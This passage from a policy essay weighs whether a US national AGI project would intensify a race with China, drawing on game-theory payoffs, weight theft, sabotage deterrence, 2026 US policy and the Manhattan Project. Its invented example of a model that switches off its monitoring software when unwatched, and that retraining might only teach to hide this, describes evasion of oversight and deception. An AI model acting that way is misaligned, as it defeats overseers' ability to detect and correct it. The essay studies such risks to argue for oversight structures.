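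Someone who accepts the lead mechanism can answer that the year is for safety work. That work would help only if its results also reached Chinese developers, because China would have AGI when the year was over, and an unsafe Chinese system could undo the benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a precedent for this kind of sharing. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal.

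### The Manhattan Trap

In Gwern's scenario, China waits for a year while its rival pulls ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that China would not wait. It begins by granting two assumptions that supporters of a race need, that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If the advantage were not decisive, losing the race would be tolerable, and if China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing.

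Katzke and Futerman argue that three dangers follow. Superintelligence might disable the nuclear forces that deter an attack on China, so the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might strike first. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of a system that could defeat any army, because a decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to rise very fast, and methods of control are most likely to fall behind when that happens. If the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

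The first danger creates a dilemma about secrecy. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If they cannot, China has a reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to escape, none of them attractive:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no race to win.
- The project might stay hidden, which is unlikely when others can monitor its data centres, energy use and suppliers.
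- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The dilemma allows for other outcomes. Spies might steal enough to reassure China without closing the gap, and a government can feel threatened but still decide not to attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that appears harmless, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself.

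Katzke and Futerman also dispute that a race is inevitable. They model the two countries' choice as a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the probability that China holds back is p, the United States can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, an agreement could work even if each side seriously doubted the other, and inspections would not need to be perfect.

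A president's choice depends heavily on the value they place on racing alone. If they valued it at 9 instead of 2, they would need to think Chinese restraint more likely than not before holding back themselves. If they valued it at 12, they would race whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman use the three dangers to justify the low figure, but officials who founded a project to win would probably not accept that figure.

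Another of their examples shows how such officials might reason. The US government believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, the highest level of enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it will accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent risk of losing to China. It would hold back if a verified agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 per cent. Founding a project to beat China would instead raise that chance.

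### Stolen weights

The espionage half of the dilemma mostly concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, so theft can quickly eliminate most of a lead.

Suppose American companies have a six-month lead over China and a 50 per cent chance of losing their weights to it, and that China would be only two months behind if it had them. The companies' expected lead is then four months. A government project with a 12-month lead and the same risk of theft would have an expected lead of seven months. If better security reduced the risk to 30 per cent, the expected lead would be nine months. If the project attracted more attacks and the risk rose to 80 per cent, the expected lead would be four months, the same as the companies'.

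Forethought is unsure whether a single project would raise or lower the risk of theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and access to the best government protection. But it would be a more tempting target, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than all the companies combined. The government could also provide strong security for several separate companies or require them to have it. Forethought concludes that centralising would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal.

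Strict security has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that isolating computers and closely monitoring staff could deter talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one place would make it easier to destroy. They add that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Managers might never learn whether a theft had succeeded. If they feared that China already had their latest model, they would feel nearly as much pressure to race as if they had no lead.

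### Sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter each side from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

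Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and puts a probability on each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent). Chinese intelligence will probably follow American progress closely, but influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon.
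- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American development by at least six months (60 per cent). Fear of escalation counts against this, as does the hope of catching up by ordinary means.
- If it does, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage works as the theory predicts. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of serious Chinese sabotage followed by an American refusal to back down. Deterrence is therefore a poor reason to be relaxed about starting a project. A six-month delay would also remove half of a 12-month lead.

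Critics say that MAIM lacks the clear red lines that deterrence needs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that one activity is plainly worth deterring: using a large fleet of AIs to design the next generation without human researchers. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague thresholds, since nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke American nuclear retaliation, yet no rival seems willing to test the limit.

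Another objection was that a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still steer the country towards less provocative methods and make it spend resources on protection. If it hid and fortified its data centres while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have proof of its hostile intent.

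This reply is awkward for a project founded to beat China. Such a project would have strong reasons to fortify its data centres and keep its work secret, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to punish that behaviour. Private companies could cross the same red line by automating their research, so leaving AI development to them would not remove the danger. But their work would probably look less like a national bid for dominance, and their data centres would be harder to disable all at once.

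### The best case for racing

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: the United States could lose it, it could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They share the second and third concerns with Katzke and Futerman, but they do not assume that China is already racing. They say that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the idea that it is racing comes mainly from Americans. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be strange in the middle of a race. They fear that China may feel compelled to race if that idea takes hold.

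Aschenbrenner had already used the third risk to argue for racing. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that a healthy lead would give the United States room "to 'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary, to get safety right". American negotiators could then use their position to establish an international safety regime. The argument is strongest if China will go as fast as it can whatever the United States does. In that case an American project would not make China go faster, and the top row of the project cases in the table, with its 18-month lead, applies. Hsu's report of coordinated planning in China gives some support to this assumption, although planning to stay at the frontier is very different from going as fast as possible.

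Rendall and colleagues argue that this plan works only if China does not start a war to prevent an American victory, and if the winner can then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator at home. Their strongest objection is that the US might not use its lead to pause. The Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If the government does not intend to pause, its lead reduces the chance of a Chinese victory but does not make the American system any safer.

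The United States may also be able to protect its lead without a project. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would have a negligible effect on the race, so small that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. If that is right, the United States can regulate its companies without giving up its lead.

### China at the end of 2026

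How strongly China could respond depends first on chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its access to what it needs most. Satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, also show a gap. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with up to 286 megawatts for its computers, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that it has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and projects that it will remain far behind until at least 2028.

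China does have plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) presents this as its best chance of narrowing the gap. China also rents chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The national project that Berg and Ho imagined would have had 27 million by then, nearly ten times as many.

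These figures suggest that China would struggle to respond fully, at least by building data centres. Forethought named this possibility as one of the main ways its best guess could be wrong. If China lacks the computing power to speed up, centralising might lengthen the American lead and reduce racing after all.

But Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) puts the American lead at three to six months and attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. If China can stay within six months with far fewer chips, pooling American chips might extend the lead by far less than a year. In November 2026 the US government and American developers moved to block all three of these sources, and Parekh expects the lead to grow to nine months.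 By those estimates, the restrictions would add three to six months without a merger. They may also leave China more dependent on theft, and a central project would be the obvious target.

China's own policy changed that autumn. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for technology that is already public, AsiaOne reported. Rendall and colleagues had cited the lack of strict technology controls as evidence that no arms race was under way, so the proposal slightly weakens their evidence. In November China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to the news outlet ifeng. A government preparing to reach superintelligence whatever the consequences would have little reason to set such standards.

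The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the leadership to anything, but it strongly suggests that at least some senior people in China take superintelligence seriously.

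In 2024 Todd and Gwern could reasonably fear that an American project would alert a Chinese government that was paying little attention to AI. By December 2026 that government had probably already noticed AI's importance, so it would learn less about that from a project, but it would still learn what the United States meant to do with AI. Chinese officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason to want joint limits, and the two governments had planned their first dedicated talks on AI for the autumn, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Those officials would find it much harder to argue for limits in Beijing if Washington had just founded a project to win the AI race.

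## What motive would a project started now have?

A project's founding motive affects racing only if it changes what people do, especially whether they stop when something looks dangerous. Judging by the evidence from late 2026, a US project would probably aim to beat China. The government has also begun asking AI companies for safety measures, but most are modest and voluntary.

### How a motive becomes conduct

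The motive first affects who joins the project. A president who wants to win a race to AGI will look for a director who has delivered large programmes fast, and that director will tend to hire similar people. Researchers who think such a race is reckless will be reluctant to join, so the project would start with few people inclined to object.

A project's motive also affects what counts as success. Progress against China has visible measures, such as test scores, chips installed and months of lead. Safety has few, because no one can count the disasters that didn't happen. Even a director who cares about both will know fairly precisely how much of the lead a three-month pause would use up, but only vaguely how much it would reduce the risk.

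Competition makes secrecy seem necessary, and that secrecy covers failures as well as successes. Any project would have to guard its model weights, but managers whose purpose was safety could publish their failures, or even share them with Chinese developers. Managers who had to win would be more likely to see evidence that their model was untrustworthy as a weakness and conceal it, and fewer outsiders could then check their explanation of that evidence.

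The last channel is political. Forethought argues that leaders who promised to win would find it hard to slow down. That argument depends on how others will judge them. If a president asks Congress for $200 billion to beat China, opponents can judge the project by whether it stays ahead. If it pauses and a Chinese company releases a better model that month, the pause looks like a failure. A president who asked for the same money to keep AI under control would be in more trouble for carrying on and having an accident than for pausing and falling behind.

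### One warning sign in two projects

Suppose testers find that a project's newest model switches off its monitoring software when nobody seems to be watching. The managers had planned to use this model to help design the next one. The testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the behaviour comes from a hidden aim that would lead to catastrophe, and they expect a three-month investigation to reduce the risk to 2 per cent. These figures are invented.

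In a project chartered to beat China, the testers report to the head of training, who has promised the next model by a certain date. If a model behaves badly in a test, the easiest response is to retrain it until it passes. That takes a week, and it may only teach the model to hide the behaviour better. Outside specialists could judge whether the fix was genuine, but they have no security clearance. If the testers persist, the director must ask the White House for a three-month delay and explain why a project meant to be first should pause. The work can therefore continue even if nobody is especially reckless.

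In a project with a charter to build AI safely, work stops after a failed test until the head of safety approves a restart. The managers can send the evidence to outside laboratories, and a delay does not count against them. A director who wanted to continue would have to justify it, whereas in the beat-China project, anyone who wanted to stop because of the same evidence would have to justify stopping.

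The motive would affect the decision of even a director who weighed everything carefully, through the director's enmity toward rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is 1 when a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster. The investigation removes 8 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If the pause also raises China's chance of winning by 15 points, it is worthwhile only when enmity is below about 0.53 (8 divided by 15). A director with enmity of 1 would continue, while one with enmity of 0.2 would count China's gain as a loss of only 3 points and would pause.

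| Rise in China's chance of winning if the project pauses | Director with enmity of 1 | Director with enmity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Pauses | Pauses |
| 15 points | Continues | Pauses |
| 50 points | Continues | Continues |

With these figures, the motive determines the decision only when the pause would raise China's chance by between 8 and 40 points. Outside that range, a director set on beating China and a cautious one would make the same choice, pausing to investigate if the lead is long enough and continuing if it is very short.

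### Do incentives matter more than purpose?

That last result supports the common objection that an organisation's incentives and structure determine its conduct and its stated purpose hardly matters. AI companies are good evidence for this. OpenAI began as a non-profit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Researchers alarmed by its pace left to found Anthropic, which now releases some of the most capable models in the world. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Founders who cared about safety could not prevent this, so a charter that emphasises safety might not either.

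One reply is that these companies had to compete for customers and investors. A single project funded by Congress would have no domestic competitors, so its managers would have more freedom to act on their purpose. Another reply is that a project's founders choose its structure. Officials who want to win have little reason to give a head of safety the power to stop the work, whereas officials who fear losing control of AI would probably insist on it. So even if structure matters more than motive, motive still matters, partly because it shapes the structure.

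Both replies are sound, but there would still be a Chinese rival. If the American lead is only three to six months, as Parekh estimated for late 2026, a three-month investigation would use up at least half of it. With so short a lead, even a project with a better motive would be under a lot of pressure to race, and the two kinds of project would differ less than one would expect from their charters.

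### Signs of racing

Official US language about AI is mostly about winning. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed at state AI laws, links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". On si.gov, the official website for *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it."

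The same website lists the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, first among recent orders. His order compares the Mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Mission brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which makes it the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. But its purpose is to use AI for scientific discovery. It does not task the government with building AGI, and the companies still train their own models.

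In early October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, Trump told them to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that nobody in the administration disagreed with the president on the main point, that "we need to win".

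These statements sound more extreme than they are because the official vocabulary has changed. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and for now the new term keeps the old legal definition, which covers ordinary chatbots. A race for "Super Intelligence" is therefore not necessarily a race to build AI far beyond human ability, although a foreign official reading the slogan in translation might not realise that.

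On si.gov, winning means building the "largest SI ecosystem" and so setting global standards, rather than getting to AGI first. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, traces this idea to a split between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden officials came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it would gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

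A project aiming for market share might race less desperately than one that expected a single decisive winner, because a country that loses customers for a few months can win them back. In the example's terms, its director's enmity would be lower. But officials who doubt that AGI is coming are less likely to see a model that switches off its own monitoring as a warning of something worse, and might treat it as a defect to fix after the launch.

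### Signs of caution

The government also became more interested in safety during 2026, starting with cybersecurity. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to need special attention. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

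All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. Still, by early October the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. The order presents better security as a way to strengthen "global AI dominance".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after a series of alarming safety failures. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The one-page accord commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which Basu notes leaves room for something tougher. Amodei called it only "a start". On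 the day of the signing, Trump also supported a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leaders asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Control of models is much closer to the problem of misalignment than cybersecurity is. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but that their meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

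On 3 December the Force published dates for the promises in the accord. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract.

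Kupor and other officials argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary regulation. Their reasoning is presumably that directors who ignore a written warning may have to answer to shareholders. This is plausible for publicly traded companies, but a government project would have no shareholders, so a merger would remove the main pressure that the administration is relying on.

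### What happened to Fable and Mythos

The government took its toughest action on 12 June, ten days after the June order, when it directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week but had limited Mythos, the more capable model, to a small number of users because of its potential for cyberattacks. Anthropic took both models offline to comply.

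ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic objected that officials had not specified their national security concerns, and called the matter a "misunderstanding". It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had reviewed the concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the following day.

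The government used export controls instead of a merger to make a leading developer withdraw its best models within hours. This is a strong form of soft nationalisation, and it weakens the argument that the government needs to own AI development to stop something dangerous.

The episode is poor evidence of a cautious motive, though. The directive restricted foreigners' use of the models, which a government that only wanted to win would also do. It did not address how Anthropic trained its models or whether it could control them. Anthropic's complaint, if accurate, also suggests that officials acted without a settled procedure. A project run this way might stop suddenly for reasons its own researchers did not understand, and restart just as suddenly.

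None of the government's measures, from the Genesis Mission to the December deadlines, created a centralised project. The measures that suggest caution mostly rely on companies to supervise themselves, and leading the world is an aim of nearly all the measures, including those about safety. If Trump founded a centralised project in these conditions, its charter would very likely make winning the priority and include a section on safety controls. Amodei similarly said at the White House in September that the country could "win safely".

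### Who would be in charge

Some opponents of a project now worry less about its charter than about who would run it. The commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note who expected soft nationalisation thought taking control of AGI was the government's job, but opposed a central project during a Trump presidency. The commenter found it hard to imagine Trump leading cautiously, even if he accepted some of the risks, or leaving such an important project alone. The commenter thought it would be even worse for his administration to control AGI than for a company chief executive to use it to seize power.

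The same commenter gave reasons for more hope. Conservative lawmakers had seemed fairly receptive to arguments about human extinction, and national security professionals are paid to look ahead. If AI improved gradually, officials could also talk to systems as intelligent as themselves before any system could take over, which would impress them more than abstract arguments had.

Another participant thought this was overconfident. They agreed that AGI was obviously a matter of national security and that the government would get involved. But they doubted that Americans would ever reach a consensus that AI could rapidly improve itself, that this could let one person or group take over the world, and that such a takeover would be bad. If factions disagreed about the danger, the government might act forcefully but not carefully.

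The record since then mostly fits the second view. Curi reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition, yet according to Stan, Michael is in charge of building the system through which companies will report breaches and other incidents. "Careless" is too strong a word for a group that includes Bessent and Wiles. But the supporters of oversight did so privately, whereas Kupor said the president's instructions were that nothing may hold up innovation and that America must stay ahead while finding a safe path. A director would learn from this that slowing development was more likely to end a career than taking too much risk.

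### Where the race framing comes from

Race framing, the idea that AI development is a contest with a rival state that one side must win, has had powerful promoters. Transformer's investigation draws on a paper that its writer produced with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and two other co-authors. They trace American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon found uses for those fears:

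- **To win public money.** In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which warned about China while seeking a larger military role for AI, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million.
- **To resist regulation.** In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a Californian bill on safety testing, which it said would "let China take the lead on AI".
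- **To support a whole programme.** When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including weaker copyright restrictions on training data.

Some of the promoters were worried about AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy of restricting chips. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays urged the United States to stay ahead, later started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

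This history is good evidence that companies benefited from the race framing and spread it deliberately, but weaker evidence that they caused the policy. The Pentagon more than doubled its request for AI funding between 2021 and 2024, but it might have done so without lobbying, because the technology was improving quickly and China was building up its armed forces.

People who think the contest is real can also answer that an argument may be true even if its supporters profit from it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, though he also asks the industry to slow down. Commercial interests do not all favour confrontation. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, has called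 export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

These points show that American and Chinese companies compete closely. The claim that one country must win also assumes that the first to build superintelligence would gain an advantage the other could never reverse. Several of Trump's advisers have doubted that any country will gain such an advantage soon, and China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI. The case for competing is therefore much stronger than the case for a project that treats second place as a catastrophe.

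Even so, a government that needs money may find the framing hard to avoid. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If that is right, even officials who mainly feared losing control of AI would be tempted to ask Congress for money to beat China. Congress would then judge their project by whether it was winning.

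## How often do state projects change their purpose after they start?

A government project founded to beat China might later become an effort to keep AI under control, for example if officials saw alarming behaviour in their own models or a president reached an agreement with Beijing. A motive change is a shift like this in a project's purpose after it starts. Much of the case for an early project depends on a motive change, because people who dislike the race framing can still hope the purpose will improve once the government has a project to steer.

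A new purpose, like the founding motive, matters only if it changes what the project does. A president can declare that safety now comes first while training runs continue on the old schedule. Even a sincere change of mind may come too late, after officials have built the dangerous system or China has started a crash programme in reply.

### Why a government project might change course

The director of a national project would work close to the president, so a warning could reach the president within a day. Officials would also see the evidence for themselves, because the testers would work for the government. When a company's model misbehaves, the government usually learns what the company chooses or has to report, and the company has customers and investors to reassure.

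A single project should also be easier to stop. A president can halt one government laboratory with a single order, but halting five companies requires a legal power that covers all five, inspectors in each and probably a good defence against lawsuits. The president could also offer to halt the project if China halted its own, and could keep that promise without having to make private companies comply.

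These advantages are real but smaller than they seem. In June 2026, the government got Anthropic to withdraw its two best models within hours, without owning the company. A president with only one project would also depend on its managers for most of the information about it, and there would be no competitor to expose a problem they preferred to keep quiet.

### What keeps a project going

Money already spent makes a project harder to stop, even for people who reason carefully. In an invented example, a weapon costs $200 billion but is worth only $150 billion to a government with no rival. The government would not start if it knew it had no rival. But if it finds out after spending $120 billion, it can finish a weapon worth $150 billion for another $80 billion, so it carries on. Officials who would have to explain a wasted $120 billion to Congress have a further reason to finish.

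Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to object. The few people who learn that the belief behind a project was wrong are often its own managers, and the law forbids them to tell outsiders. Staff recruited for the original purpose may object even less, and many of them enjoy the work. Contractors, government agencies and the towns around their factories come to depend on the spending, and they can keep defending it after the original reason for it is gone.

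### The atomic bomb without a German rival

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes that Compton assumed the Germans were as capable and well informed as the Americans. They were, but in 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that it could not spare the immense effort a bomb would take, and continued with modest research on reactors.

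The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was "indirect and negative", and that he could not treat the conclusion as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

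The best evidence about the German program came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research. In November 1944 they captured papers at Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called these papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes his observation that this was eight months before the first American test. Wellerstein notes that Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945.

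Groves had a reasonable point, since spies can fail to find a bomb project that exists. But hardly any evidence could have met his standard of proof before Germany surrendered, so he could continue his own project in the meantime.

The project did not slow down, because it had another target. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Wellerstein describes a gradual move from building a deterrent to building a weapon for first use against a country that had no bomb. So the project's motive became more aggressive. The change may have been greater for the scientists than for the government, since there are some indications that Roosevelt would have used a bomb on Germany if he had had one in early 1945.

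Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the German threat had gone. *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his memoir published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, explains his decision. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Late that year, when it was evident that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to go home. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying. Rotblat refuted it, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about Rotblat's wife, who was still in Poland, and Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve.

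Rotblat's colleagues gave him several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Others thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He considered all of these people a conscientious minority and thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Many had joined specifically to stop Hitler, but this mattered less than one might expect because they found new reasons to stay.

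The Manhattan Project's closeness to the president did not help either. Roosevelt could have stopped it with one order, but he died in April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, had known almost nothing about the project and received a full briefing less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima. A new president in that position depends heavily on the people who want the project to continue.

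The war with Japan was a serious reason to finish the bomb, so the decision was not simply inertia. But *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that once there was no German or Japanese project to beat, the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what they would do when other countries, above all the Soviet Union, wanted a bomb too. They had hardly any plan for what would happen after they used the weapon.

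### An offer to give up the bomb

The United States tried to change course after the war. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working. No country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto.

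The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year. While they went on, the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Soviet scientists, helped by stolen American designs, worked on their own bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

Historians disagree about how much of the failure was due to American half-heartedness and how much to Stalin's distrust. The timing would have made agreement difficult anyway, because the United States was asking the Soviet Union to go without a weapon that the United States already had and had used, and to trust the Americans to give it up later. Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States wins a lead in AI and then negotiates a safety regime, would put Chinese officials in a similar position. A government can negotiate in a way that companies can't, but the other side may be least willing to believe it when it is furthest ahead.

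### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched the first satellites that autumn. The CIA (1975) traced the start of the "missile gap" to a 1957 intelligence estimate that the Soviet testing programme had "an extremely high priority". Analysts came to expect hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

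The forecasts depended on who made them. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the predictions made a year earlier for mid-1961. The Army and Navy had expected 50 Soviet ICBMs, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force would run the American ICBMs, so its budget would grow if the Soviet threat looked bigger.

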